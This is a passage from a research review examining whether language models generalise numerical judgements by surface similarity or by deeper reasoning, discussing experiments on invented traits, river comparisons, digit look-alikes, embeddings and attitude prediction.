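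Claude's flat line may show disbelief rather than caution, though the researchers interpret it as a more conservative way of generalising. They report in the preprint that Claude's predictions did not differ significantly from the control arm's at any individual statement. Taken literally, this includes statements 1 and 7, which the papers were about. A model that mostly ignores the finding about unicorn voices has little to generalise from. A fairer comparison between models would divide the gap at each middle statement by the gap at the nearest endpoint, but for Claude this would mean dividing one small, noisy number by another.

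### The reversal, the placebo and style

The reversal answers an obvious objection, which is that a dinosaur companion may simply sound better or worse than unicorn voices. Subtracting the control arm should remove any such difference, but the papers might have amplified it by drawing attention to the traits. In that case the gradient would have kept its direction when the researchers swapped the effects. It turned over instead, so the models must have been using the findings in the papers. (Claude adds little here, as its gradient was barely there in the first place.)

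The placebo arm tests whether academic-sounding text about strange traits is enough to cause the gradient. The placebo papers had the same style as the others and were also about invented traits, but they did not tilt the predictions, so the effect came from the content of the other papers.

The experiment doesn't rule out that stylistic similarity influences numerical judgements. All 28 statements are short, whimsical phrases that resemble each other in style about equally, so style can't explain why the predictions for statements 2 and 6 differ. To test whether similar style can lead a model to carry a number over from one case to another, the researchers would have had to vary the style of the new cases, for instance by writing some like a journal article and others like a fairy tale.

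### Is a flat middle the right expectation?

Under the researchers' null hypothesis, the papers change predictions only at statements 1 and 7. They count any systematic effect at the statements in between as generalisation based on surface similarity, which they contrast with "reasoning from first principles".

A flat middle is hard to derive from first principles. Someone who believes the papers about unicorn voices might well expect messages from mythical beings to help too. Someone who finds the papers ridiculous should ignore them, so statements 1 and 7 would have no effect either. Under the null hypothesis, a reader trusts the papers completely but thinks their findings have no bearing on even the most closely related traits.

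Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, studied how people handle questions of this kind. They showed 120 people pairs of arguments about animals and vehicles and asked which argument was stronger. In a typical argument, the premise is that one category has an unfamiliar property, such as sesamoid bones, and the conclusion is that another category has it too. People who are told that cats have such bones are more willing to believe that lions have them than that giraffes do. GPT-4 matched people's judgements on most of the patterns in the study, but GPT-3.5 did poorly on many of them.

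The one clear exception for GPT-4 was a case in which extra evidence should weaken a conclusion. If flies have a property, bees may well have it too. If flies and orangutans both have it, the property is evidently not specific to insects, and people can become less confident that bees have it. GPT-4 did not reproduce this pattern. This failure suggests shallow similarity more strongly than a gradient does, because similarity and reasoning about categories lead to different answers in this case.

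However, related animals share much of their anatomy because they share ancestors, and there is no such reason for origami birds and paper animals to affect people's happiness alike. People might therefore generalise less in the unicorn experiment than they do about bones. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no human comparison group, so nobody knows what people would do. It would be odd to call the gradient a failure of the models if people produced the same one, but if theirs were much shallower, the difference would measure how far the models overgeneralise.

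### Wording, topic and category

Neighbouring statements resemble each other mostly in meaning and share few words. "Listen to unicorn voices daily" and "Hear messages from mythical beings" have none in common. In the other three scenarios, the first two statements share at most a few small words such as "as", "a" and "made". A model that extends an effect from origami birds to paper animals must draw on the fact that origami is made of paper. The fabricated papers are longer than the statements and may have used some of the same words, so shared wording could also have contributed.

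This resemblance could still be superficial, but it is hard to tell because topic and category change together in this experiment. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) has the same problem with real categories. The four language models in that study were more likely to extend a property between two categories when one belonged to the other, as dogs belong to mammals, and when the two were more similar. Members of a category usually resemble it, so it is difficult to tell how much each factor contributes.

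Scenario 2 could help to separate them, because it has such a clear boundary. A reader who sorts the traits into clothing and food would predict a benefit for the first three statements and harm for the last four. A reader who averages by similarity would predict a more gradual change. But the regression pools all four scenarios, and pooling can blur a boundary. Suppose a reader sorts every column into categories, as follows, and assigns +1 to anything in the same category as statement 1 and −1 to anything in the same category as statement 7:

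| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper things, then other things | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clothing, then food and drink | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Things to ride, tools, growing things | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sensed creatures, then companions | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

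The average has an intermediate step, although only one of the four scenarios has one. The average is still much more abrupt than a smooth slope, so the results do count against a reader who sorts the traits in exactly this way, without any doubt. They don't count against a reader who is unsure where the boundaries lie, or who also thinks that fruit that pulses with energy has something in common with garments that shift with emotions. The models' predictions are on GitHub, so anyone could plot the scenarios separately. A gradual change within the clothing and within the food, with no jump between them, would be good evidence for similarity over category.

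### From the prompt to training

Pataranutaporn and colleagues use the experiment to help explain errors that the models make about real people, such as overrating education. Those errors come from training, whereas the misleading information in the experiment was in the prompt. A model may treat a paper in its prompt quite differently from the millions of documents it was trained on. It may also take the papers in a prompt as a request to apply them.

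*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) studied how models extend a fact learned in training from one entity to others. The researchers invented eight entities with nonsense names, grouped them by shared nonsense properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of small and medium-sized models. They also gave one entity an extra property. For another entity in the same group, the models then assigned this property a higher probability than similar properties from other groups. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Since the names gave no indication of which entities belonged together, this is consistent with the models generalising along groups they had learned.

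Facts from training can therefore also spread to related cases, which supports Pataranutaporn and colleagues' broader idea. But when a prompt implied different groups from those in training, the models followed the prompt. The pattern in a context-injection experiment may thus reflect the material in the prompt more than the model's existing associations. Sobotka and colleagues also found that larger models generalised less than smaller ones after the same amount of training on these facts. It is not known whether this is true of the four models in the unicorn experiment, which are all even larger or of undisclosed size.

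Education is also a poor match for the invented traits because it is familiar. Models' training data includes a vast amount of writing about education and happiness, some of which is wrong or ignores income. A model could overrate education by learning this writing accurately, without confusing education with something similar.

### Invented traits as a method

Invented circumstances are useful because a model cannot have memorised facts about them, such as how satisfied the owners of singing mushrooms are. The researchers also decide exactly what evidence the model receives, and they can reverse it. They could hardly do that with income or health without contradicting what the model has learned.

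Using invented traits allows this control but leaves no right answer. No features determine how a laughing car affects life satisfaction, so nobody can say which traits are similar in a relevant way. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take the true effect of every trait to be zero. By that standard, the models were already wrong at statements 1 and 7, even though the null hypothesis allows them to follow the papers there. For the statements in between, the experiment can show that a model used some features, but not that those features were wrong.

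The traits also carry associations, because dragons and unicorns appear in centuries of stories. A prompt full of them may lead a model to treat the whole exercise as fiction. Nonsense words like those of Sobotka and colleagues avoid this. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) instead uses tasks that resemble invented languages, which separate the content of an instruction from familiar patterns of words. Based on the results, the paper argues that such patterns alone cannot explain what models do.

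Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They list their use of "stylized, synthetic prompts" as a limitation and call for tests with real policy questions. But elsewhere they describe the results as direct evidence that models extrapolate along semantic associations "rather than abstract reasoning". The experiment supports the claim about semantic associations well, but it does not rule out abstract reasoning, because it has no condition in which abstract reasoning would have given a different answer.

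### The case for the researchers' reading

Still, there is good evidence for their interpretation. The gradient appeared in three models from three companies and reversed when the effects did. OpenAI made GPT-4o mini, the embedding model and the model that wrote the papers, but the result doesn't depend on this, because the gradient was as clear in Google's Gemma as in GPT-4o mini.

A sensible Bayesian could produce the same gradient, but only with suitable beliefs about moondust, humming garden tools and talking household objects. Each model's answers would have to reflect such beliefs in every scenario, and also follow the order given by a general-purpose embedding model. Similarity of meaning is a simpler explanation, because it needs only one rule for all four scenarios. The match with the embedding order would be only partly a coincidence, however, because embeddings reflect ordinary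 categories, and a reader who relied on those categories would follow roughly the same order.

The models were answering questions about people with jobs, illnesses and families, and an absurd paper about one trait changed their answers about people with a different trait. The models gave only a number, so a user could not have seen why. Suppose an official adds a study of one cash-transfer programme to a prompt and then asks about several others. If the study shifts each estimate according to how similar the programmes sound, the official has a problem, whether or not the model reached the estimates by reasoning. The experiment makes this risk plausible, but it does not show how large the risk would be with real programmes, about which the model has other information.

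### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of the invented-traits experiment. Powdthavee himself came closest to replicating it in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, a 2026 study of six models. He again described survey respondents to the models and asked them to estimate each respondent's life satisfaction, but he did not use the invented traits or the fabricated papers.

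One part of that study resembles the unicorn experiment in changing a single clause of a long profile. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted the life satisfaction of 2,000 respondents ten times each, with only the income changed each time. The prediction rose by 0.154 points for each step on the ten-step income scale, or about 1.4 points from bottom to top. A recent Claude model can therefore be quite sensitive to one clause. But income is a very familiar trait, and the prompt contained no research papers, so the result doesn't show whether the model would treat the unicorns as real, let alone generalise from them.

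### Crossing shared words with shared category

A better test would vary wording and category independently. Suppose the fabricated papers again report that listening to unicorn voices daily raises life satisfaction. The new traits could then be:

| | Contact with a mythical creature | No such contact |
|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the papers | Listens to unicorn songs daily | Listens to customers' voices daily at a unicorn start-up |
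| Shares no words that matter | Hears a griffin speak each morning | Repairs old clocks each morning |

A unicorn start-up is a private company worth more than a billion dollars. A model that relies on wording would raise its predictions for both traits in the top row, while one that relies on category would raise them for both traits in the left column.

Most models would probably respond to both shared words and shared category, and the design can measure the effect of each. In a made-up example, the papers raise the predictions by 0.50 and 0.20 points in the top row and by 0.40 and 0.05 in the bottom row. Sharing words then adds 0.10 in the left column (0.50 − 0.40) and 0.15 in the right (0.20 − 0.05), an average of 0.125. Sharing a category adds 0.30 in the top row and 0.35 in the bottom row, an average of 0.325, which is more than twice the effect of sharing words.

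Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of good and bad behaviour and changed their meaning by altering a few words, or even one letter. In one description, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. In the altered version, the person cuts it off to shave him. People rated the first act −2.94 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 and the second +0.48. A mini version of GPT-4 rated them −3.90 and −3.82.

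Across all 30 pairs, the change of wording moved the average rating by 2.20 points among the 374 human participants and by 0.42 points for GPT-4 mini. The instructions warned that surprising words were not errors, so the model had no reason to treat "shave" as a misprint. The average ratings from two other models, Llama-3.1 70b and a version of it trained on data from psychology experiments, moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points. This is much stronger evidence for the influence of wording than the unicorn gradient, because the altered descriptions have a different meaning and the human ratings show that people notice. But these are also older models, and the study did not test descriptions whose words change while the meaning stays the same.

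*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) comes nearer to having both conditions, and the models it tests include GPT-5.2. Focus particles are small Japanese words with meanings such as "only" and "also". The Japanese sentences for "Only Taro came" and "Taro did not come" can differ in a single particle, because the particle for "only" requires a negative verb. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They mostly gave the same answer when the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs but kept the logic. All of them had trouble with sentences that look alike but mean different things, and they often got these wrong with high confidence. Wording therefore still misleads much newer models in some cases, at least when the answer is yes, no or "unknown". It is not yet known whether wording shifts numerical answers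 in the same way.

For numerical judgements, the crossed design would need a control arm without the papers and a reversed arm as in the original experiment, because working at a start-up has its own effect on life satisfaction. The predictions for the unicorn listener would show how far each model accepts the papers to begin with. Dozens of sets of traits would be better than four, with separate results for each set. Writing half of the new traits in the style of the papers would also test stylistic similarity. Human readers should answer the same questions after seeing the same papers.

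Ideally, the researchers would choose traits that make the griffin and the start-up equally close to the unicorn voices according to the embedding model, so that embedding similarity could not explain any difference in their effects. Embeddings respond strongly to shared words, as Frias found with the reversed instructions, so the start-up may be closer however they phrase it. In that case, a larger effect for the griffin would be even more informative, because it would be the opposite of what embedding similarity predicts.

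## Experiments that set surface cues against what a model knows

Nobody knows how satisfied the owner of a dinosaur companion should be, so a model's answer can't be checked against the facts. When a question has a known answer, such as the length of a river, researchers can pick cases where a cue in the text suggests one answer and the facts another. They can also ask the model for the facts separately, to find out whether a wrong answer comes from ignorance or from knowledge that the model didn't use.

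### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked the models which of two things has the larger or smaller value of some attribute, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The ten attributes include building height, country population, the heat of chilli peppers and the atomic number of elements. For most attributes, they took about 1,000 of the best-known entries in Wikidata, a public database.

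Every pair appeared in 12 prompts. The researchers used three wordings to ask for the larger value and three to ask for the smaller, and they listed the two items in both orders for each wording. In separate prompts, they asked for the values themselves, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. If a model gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 6,650 km for the Nile but then picks the Danube as the longer river, its choice contradicts its own numbers.

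Ranking the pairs by the models' own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than their direct choices did, and the smallest models' direct choices were barely better than guesses. The gap between the two methods may be slightly exaggerated, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth. Direct choices improved with model size, but rankings by number did not always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked pairs by number more accurately than much bigger models, yet did worse when they had to choose directly.

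### Popularity, order and association

Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues that might explain the direct choices. A model might favour the more popular of the two things, judged by page views, or whichever comes first or second in the question. It might also favour a name that tends to occur near words for large sizes, a cue they call semantic co-occurrence.

They measured co-occurrence with word embeddings. For rivers, they averaged the embeddings of five words such as "longest" and "deep" to get a vector *v*⁺, and those of five words such as "shortest" and "narrow" to get *v*⁻. The score of a river whose name has the embedding *e* is then

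$$\cos(e,\;v^+-v^-)$$

This score predicts that the Mystic River (113 km) is longer than the Bega River (256 km), and that a jalapeño is hotter than Pepper X, which is actually about 150 times as hot.

Only this last cue is a kind of similarity, the semantic similarity between a name and words for size. Popularity and order are also surface cues, but they don't involve resemblance between cases. Popularity probably affects a model through its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links a model's popularity ratings to how often the rated things appear in that text.

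These cues are often helpful. In the researchers' pairs, the more popular country had the larger population 68% of the time, and the more popular river was the longer one 61% of the time. A model that lacks the values would therefore do better than chance by picking the more popular country or river. It would do worse than chance with chemical elements, where the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the famous ones.

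To separate the cues from knowledge and from each other, the researchers sorted the questions by four yes-or-no properties: whether popularity, order, co-occurrence and the model's own numbers each favoured the right answer. They then drew equally many questions from each of the 16 combinations. For each property *F*, they calculated a risk ratio, which compares the model's accuracy with and without it:

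$$RR_F=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid F=1)}{P(\text{correct}\mid F=0)}$$

If a model is right 66% of the time when popularity favours the right answer and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the risk ratio is 1.1.

Order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model preferred (a risk ratio of almost 2). The risk ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers increased with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

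So the cue closest to surface similarity had the weakest effect, perhaps partly because the measure is crude. Five adjectives and ready-made word embeddings only roughly capture what a model associates with the Mystic River, and a noisy measure makes a real effect look smaller.

The evidence for order is also the most secure, because the researchers could swap two names and leave everything else alone. They could not change how famous the Mystic River is, so something else about famous rivers might explain the effect of popularity. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could explain the effects of popularity and co-occurrence if it had a risk ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.6 with both the cue and the model's accuracy.

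### Predicting a model's choice without its numbers

Lehmann and colleagues next tried to predict each choice from the cues alone. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes:

$$P(\text{model picks the first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2)}}$$

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first thing is the more popular one and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ is 1 if its name is closer to the words for large sizes. The constant *b*₀ measures any general preference for the first or second position. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on questions they had left out of the fitting.

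The formula predicted 59% of Llama3-1B's choices, 60% of OLMo2-1B's, 70% of OLMo2-7B's and 65% of Qwen3-32B's. It predicted the two 1B models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, so those choices must have contradicted the numbers more than about 40% of the time. In the largest models, the numbers predicted choices better than the formula did, so the choices must have contradicted them less than about 35% of the time.

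A model that chose at random would contradict its numbers half the time, so the 1B models may mostly be making noisy choices. The comparison also favours the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the behaviour it had to predict. If a model always picked the first name, the formula would predict every choice without information about rivers, while the model's numbers would predict only about half of them. Since order was the strongest cue, much of the formula's success may come from *b*₀. The result shows that small models often don't use what they know, but it is weaker evidence that association or popularity guides their choices instead.

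### What changes with size

The most informative questions are those where the formula based on surface cues and the model's own numbers predict different choices. On these questions, models were usually right when they chose the answer their numbers predicted and usually wrong when they chose the one the cues predicted. The 1B models more often followed the cues, while the largest models more often followed their numbers.

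The larger models also relied on their numbers more selectively, tending to follow them when the two values were far apart and when the numbers were accurate and stable across wordings. The gap between the two values (on a logarithmic scale) was larger where the model followed its numbers than where it followed the cues, by 0.79 standard deviations at 32 billion parameters but only 0.04 at 1 billion. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose better between the two strategies, and that this explains why they beat smaller models whose numbers are just as good.

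A model could also produce this pattern without switching between two strategies. Suppose it has a rough sense of how much longer one river is than the other, and popularity adds a constant 0.2 in favour of the famous one. It would choose the famous river if the obscure one were longer by 0.1 on the same scale, but not if the obscure one were longer by 1. Its answers would follow its numbers when the gap is large and the cue when the gap is small. A better sense of length would make the pattern stronger, as it was in the larger models.

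### What changes with written reasoning

The researchers also let the three Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering. This raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and raised how often their choices agreed with their own numbers by nearly the same amount. In the balanced questions, all three cues became negligible for the 8B and 32B models, but order remained decisive for the 1.7B model.

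Even when a model reasons in writing, its comparisons sometimes contradict the numbers it gave earlier. In some of the written reasoning, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. In other cases, it came up with different numbers from before. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B directly for the heights of two mountains, it gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier. When they asked which is lower, it put them at about 1,482 m and 1,547 m in its reasoning and chose Mount Davis. This contradicts its first pair of numbers but is correct, since the real heights are 979 m and 1,534 m. A contradiction therefore doesn't always mean that a model ignored something it knew, because sometimes the first number was a bad guess.

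The rivers and mountains in the study are well known, and their measurements are publicly available, but the pairings are mostly new because few texts compare the Mystic River with the Bega. The study shows that surface cues can keep a model from using a value it has learned. It doesn't show a model applying one river's value to another river with a similar-sounding name.

### Numbers that look alike

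In the river questions, the misleading cues came from names and their positions. Digits can mislead as well, because 785 is both a quantity and a string of three characters. In the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, both the values of the numbers and the digit edits between them (the edit distance) explained part of the variation. The researchers measured distance in value with a formula that psychologists use because people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones:

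$$d(x,y)=1-e^{-|\ln x-\ln y|}=1-\frac{\text{smaller}}{\text{larger}}$$

The researchers add a tiny constant so the formula also works for zero. They turn either distance into a similarity by dividing it by the largest distance in the set and subtracting the result from 1.

Take 100 and 900. One substitution turns the first into the second, and the largest edit distance between numbers from 0 to 999 is 3, so their similarity as strings is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. In value, 900 is nine times as large, so their similarity is only 1/9, or 0.11. For 899 and 900, it is the other way round:

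| Pair | Edits needed | Similarity as strings | Similarity in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 899 and 900 | 3 | 0 | 0.999 |

The rating question, "How similar are the two numbers?", is ambiguous, since someone comparing phone extensions could reasonably call 100 and 900 similar. Marjieh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with labels from computer programming. With int(100) and int(900), which marks the numbers as whole numbers, edit distance explained about 8 percentage points more of the variation than value alone, compared with 12 without labels. With str(100) and str(900), which marks them as text, it explained about 21 more. The models responded to the intended meaning, but the look of the digits still had some influence even when the label made clear that the numbers were whole numbers.

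In the test most relevant to unfamiliar inputs, three of the models also rated numbers in base 4, an uncommon notation that uses only the digits 0 to 3. In base 4, 63 and 64 are written as 333 and 1000, so neighbouring values can look completely different. For Llama-3.1-70b, the share of variation explained by edit distance alone rose from 11% in ordinary notation to 37% in base 4, while the share explained by value fell from 78% to 34%. GPT-4o changed in the same direction but less, from 36% to 43% for edit distance and from 43% to 30% for value. This suggests that models rely more on appearance when a number's value is harder to work out. But numbers are also longer in base 4 (999 becomes 33213), which may account for part of the change.

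In the test-tube task, where a model chose the concentration closest to a target, Llama-3.1-70b picked the number that looked more like the target 11% of the time with three-digit numbers and 19% with five-digit numbers. These errors are more convincing evidence of a surface effect than those of the smaller Llama model, which was close to guessing. GPT-4o's almost perfect score may be less impressive than it seems, because a model could get every question right by matching the first digit, which is itself a similarity between strings. The researchers made the look-alike by lowering the target's first digit by one, and the right answer by keeping the first digit and changing the rest. For a target of 331, the options might be 231 and 357.

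The researchers in these experiments varied lexical similarity at the level of digits. The numbers are familiar to the model, although many of the triplets are probably new. When the model makes an error, it picks the option that looks more like the target, as the surface-similarity hypothesis predicts. But it is choosing between two numbers in the prompt, whereas a numerical judgement requires it to produce one.

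### The same quantity in another notation

Two numbers can also differ in format. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The first is 570, so the answer is 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time.

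Each prompt contained one solved example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever its value, and the researchers conclude that the two were superficially imitating the example. The other models made more varied mistakes. The researchers could usually identify the larger number from the open models' internal states, and ordinary fine-tuning raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the failures.

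The study varied stylistic similarity (format) and used numbers that the models could handle separately. It shows that a change of format can stop a model from using what it has worked out, but it included no similar-looking case from which the model might have borrowed a wrong value. None of the models in the main tests wrote out their reasoning first, and a model that did could convert 5.7 × 10² to 570.

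### Numbers in embeddings

The look of digits also affects the embeddings that researchers use to measure similarity. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical quantities. In the two models they examined in most detail, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across many triplets of quantities, the two that are closer in reality had the more similar embeddings 68% of the time on average, and 75% of the time for the best model (chance would give 50%).

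Opitz and Michail then compared 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals with each other. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity between embeddings matched similarity between the strings better than it matched closeness in value. They also trained a regression to reweight the embedding dimensions, in case the embeddings contain the values but cosine similarity gives too little weight to the dimensions that hold them. This improved average accuracy on new pairs only from 67% to 68%.

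Embedding models don't answer questions about people or rivers, so this isn't evidence about numerical judgements. It does show a problem with using embeddings to order cases, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did with the invented traits. Those traits contain no numbers. If a researcher ordered people by income in the same way, a monthly income of 2,500 might be closer to 7,500 than to 3,000, and an estimate that correctly followed income would look erratic. (OpenAI's embedding model was not among the 24.)

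### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Two lines of work on categories provide supporting evidence, although neither concerns numbers. In the first, the misleading cue is grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

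To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. One pattern always went with facts about countries, for instance, and another with facts about creative works. They then tested the facts in the usual pattern for their area and in one from a different area. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same grammatical type, or paraphrased the whole sentence. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

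| Wording | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model did worse when a fact about a country appeared in a pattern that belonged to another area. Unfamiliar wording alone can't explain this, because using synonyms in the usual pattern hardly affected accuracy, and paraphrasing that pattern lowered it only to 0.84. The low accuracy with random words shows that the Paris example is not typical of these models. The results with antonyms are harder to interpret, because a helpful person might well also answer "France" to a defective question like "Where is Paris undefined?"

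Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. When GPT-4o had to identify the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy with synonyms was 0.69 for patterns they counted as belonging to the task and 0.36 for the others. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included the relevant dataset. The way they sorted the patterns also weakens the results. For each input, they counted a pattern as belonging to the task if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as foreign if it did not. A model that failed with the original wording will probably fail again with synonyms, even if it has learned no link between grammar and subject.

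The OLMo-2 experiment is therefore better evidence than the unicorn experiment, because it varied stylistic similarity while keeping the facts the same. The model already knew the facts, and only their pairing with particular sentence patterns was new. When a fact appeared in a foreign pattern, a model failed to give an answer it otherwise gave. A similar effect on ratings would be a clear sign that surface similarity influences them, but no result here shows that effect.

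### Language against code

The second line of work, a set of experiments on "feature strength" from 2026, comes closer to testing new cases. Researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two classes. In one experiment, the first class was all code with Spanish text and the second was all English prose, so the model could get perfect results in training by separating either Spanish from English or code from prose. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and on code with English text, combinations that were not in the fine-tuning data, it sorted them by language.

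They repeated this with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features, including tone, formality, capital letters and whether the passage contains false claims. They could give each feature a single strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicted which feature the model would follow. The prediction was right 92% of the time for pairs they had left out when calculating the strengths. Language and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features, while lying was among the weakest. In one test, the model sorted a passage by its lack of emotional language even though every sentence in it was false.

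In these experiments, the competing features cover wording, style and content, and the test passages combine them in new ways. The results suggest that when several cues fit the known cases equally well, a model may extend the most conspicuous one to new cases. Nothing in the training examples made code the right criterion, so sorting by language wasn't a mistake. When the prompt named the feature the researchers wanted, the fine-tuned model usually relied on it more. The researchers also warn that at least one of their many conclusions is probably wrong.

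A similar experiment with ratings would first show the model examples with a consistent pattern, such as formal descriptions always going with high incomes and high life satisfaction. The model would then rate the life satisfaction of a rich person described in casual language and a poor person described in formal language. Unlike the sorting task, this one would have better and worse answers, because life satisfaction is somewhat related to income but not to how formal the description is.

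## Evidence that models also use deeper structure

A model that relied only on surface similarity would have no basis for an answer when no known case resembles the new one. Researchers have removed or overridden the resemblance in several ways, and some models still gave sensible answers.

### Predicting attitudes from unrelated ones

Americans who want the government to prioritise climate change also tend to think that guns are bad for society, although the two issues have little in common on the surface. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether GPT-4o could use links like this one. They asked 376 US adults to rate on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with 64 statements about a wide range of social questions. The correlation between the answers about climate and guns was 0.58.

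In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, then used the predictions to calculate a correlation for each pair. The model's correlations had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the human participants. When the researchers kept only the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20, using the same embedding model as the unicorn experiment, this fell only to 0.77.

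Averaging by similarity can't explain the direction of these predictions. When only one answer is known, a weighted average always equals that answer, so someone who strongly agrees with one statement would be predicted to strongly agree with all the others. But many of GPT-4o's correlations were close to −1, which means it often predicted the opposite answer.

GPT-4o's correlations were mostly near 1 or −1, while the participants' ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This apparent exaggeration is partly due to the method, because the model gave one best guess for each prompted answer, without the variation found among real people. For example, guesses of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 for the prompted answers 1 to 5 would already give a correlation of 0.94.

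In the main experiment, GPT-4o saw three or eight of a real participant's answers and predicted that person's answer to another statement, the target. The "similar" answers were about the statements closest to the target by cosine similarity. For the "dissimilar" ones, Ma and Powell excluded every statement with a similarity to the target above 0.20, then chose those whose answers correlated most with answers to the target across participants. They also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on the human data to estimate how well the target answer could be predicted from the others.

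| Answers available | GPT-4o's accuracy | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Chance was 29.4%. GPT-4o lost about three points when it had only dissimilar answers, but the random forest lost at least as much, so the dissimilar answers were probably just less informative.

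For 24 of the 64 targets, the random forest did better with three dissimilar answers than with three similar ones, gaining 3.4 points. GPT-4o also did better on these targets with dissimilar answers, but by only 0.8 points (42.0% against 41.2%). Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o can work without similarity but still relies on it somewhat. The difference in gains may exaggerate this reliance. Ma and Powell selected these targets because the random forest did better on them with dissimilar answers, so part of the random forest's gain is probably luck.

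They also found that GPT-4o usually overestimated the link between two statements when it was weaker than expected from their similarity, and underestimated it when it was stronger. This is weak evidence of a bias towards similarity, because any imprecise estimate tends to be too high for unusually weak links and too low for unusually strong ones.

GPT-4o may simply have learned from its training text that the same people tend to hold these views. That would still be evidence against the surface account, because this pattern is relevant to the prediction and largely independent of how similar the statements are. However, the researchers made the task easier by selecting the most informative dissimilar answers beforehand.

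### Rules in the number game

In the number game, a player sees a few examples, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the same concept. The player can look for a rule (even numbers) or favour numbers close to the examples. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples with existing data from people.

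A Bayesian model fitted to the answers from people and o1-mini included a setting for how strongly the player favours rules over ranges of neighbouring numbers. On a scale from 0 (only ranges) to 1 (only rules), the best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. When two examples were close together, people's acceptance of other numbers fell gradually with distance from them. O1-mini's answers showed little sign of this gradient.

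But o1-mini also hardly generalised from a single example. If the example was 10, it tended to accept only 10, while people also accepted nearby numbers and other multiples of 5 or 10. The researchers attribute this to o1-mini picking whichever concept makes the examples most probable, which for a single example is the set containing only that example. o1-mini therefore showed no gradient partly because it generalised so little, and the Bayesian model fitted it much less well than it fitted people.

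This result is evidence against the idea that models always average over neighbouring cases. It provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because closeness in value is different from surface similarity. The result may also depend on the written reasoning that o1-mini produces before it answers. Models without this step did worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and LLaMA-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number.

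### Far beyond the known values

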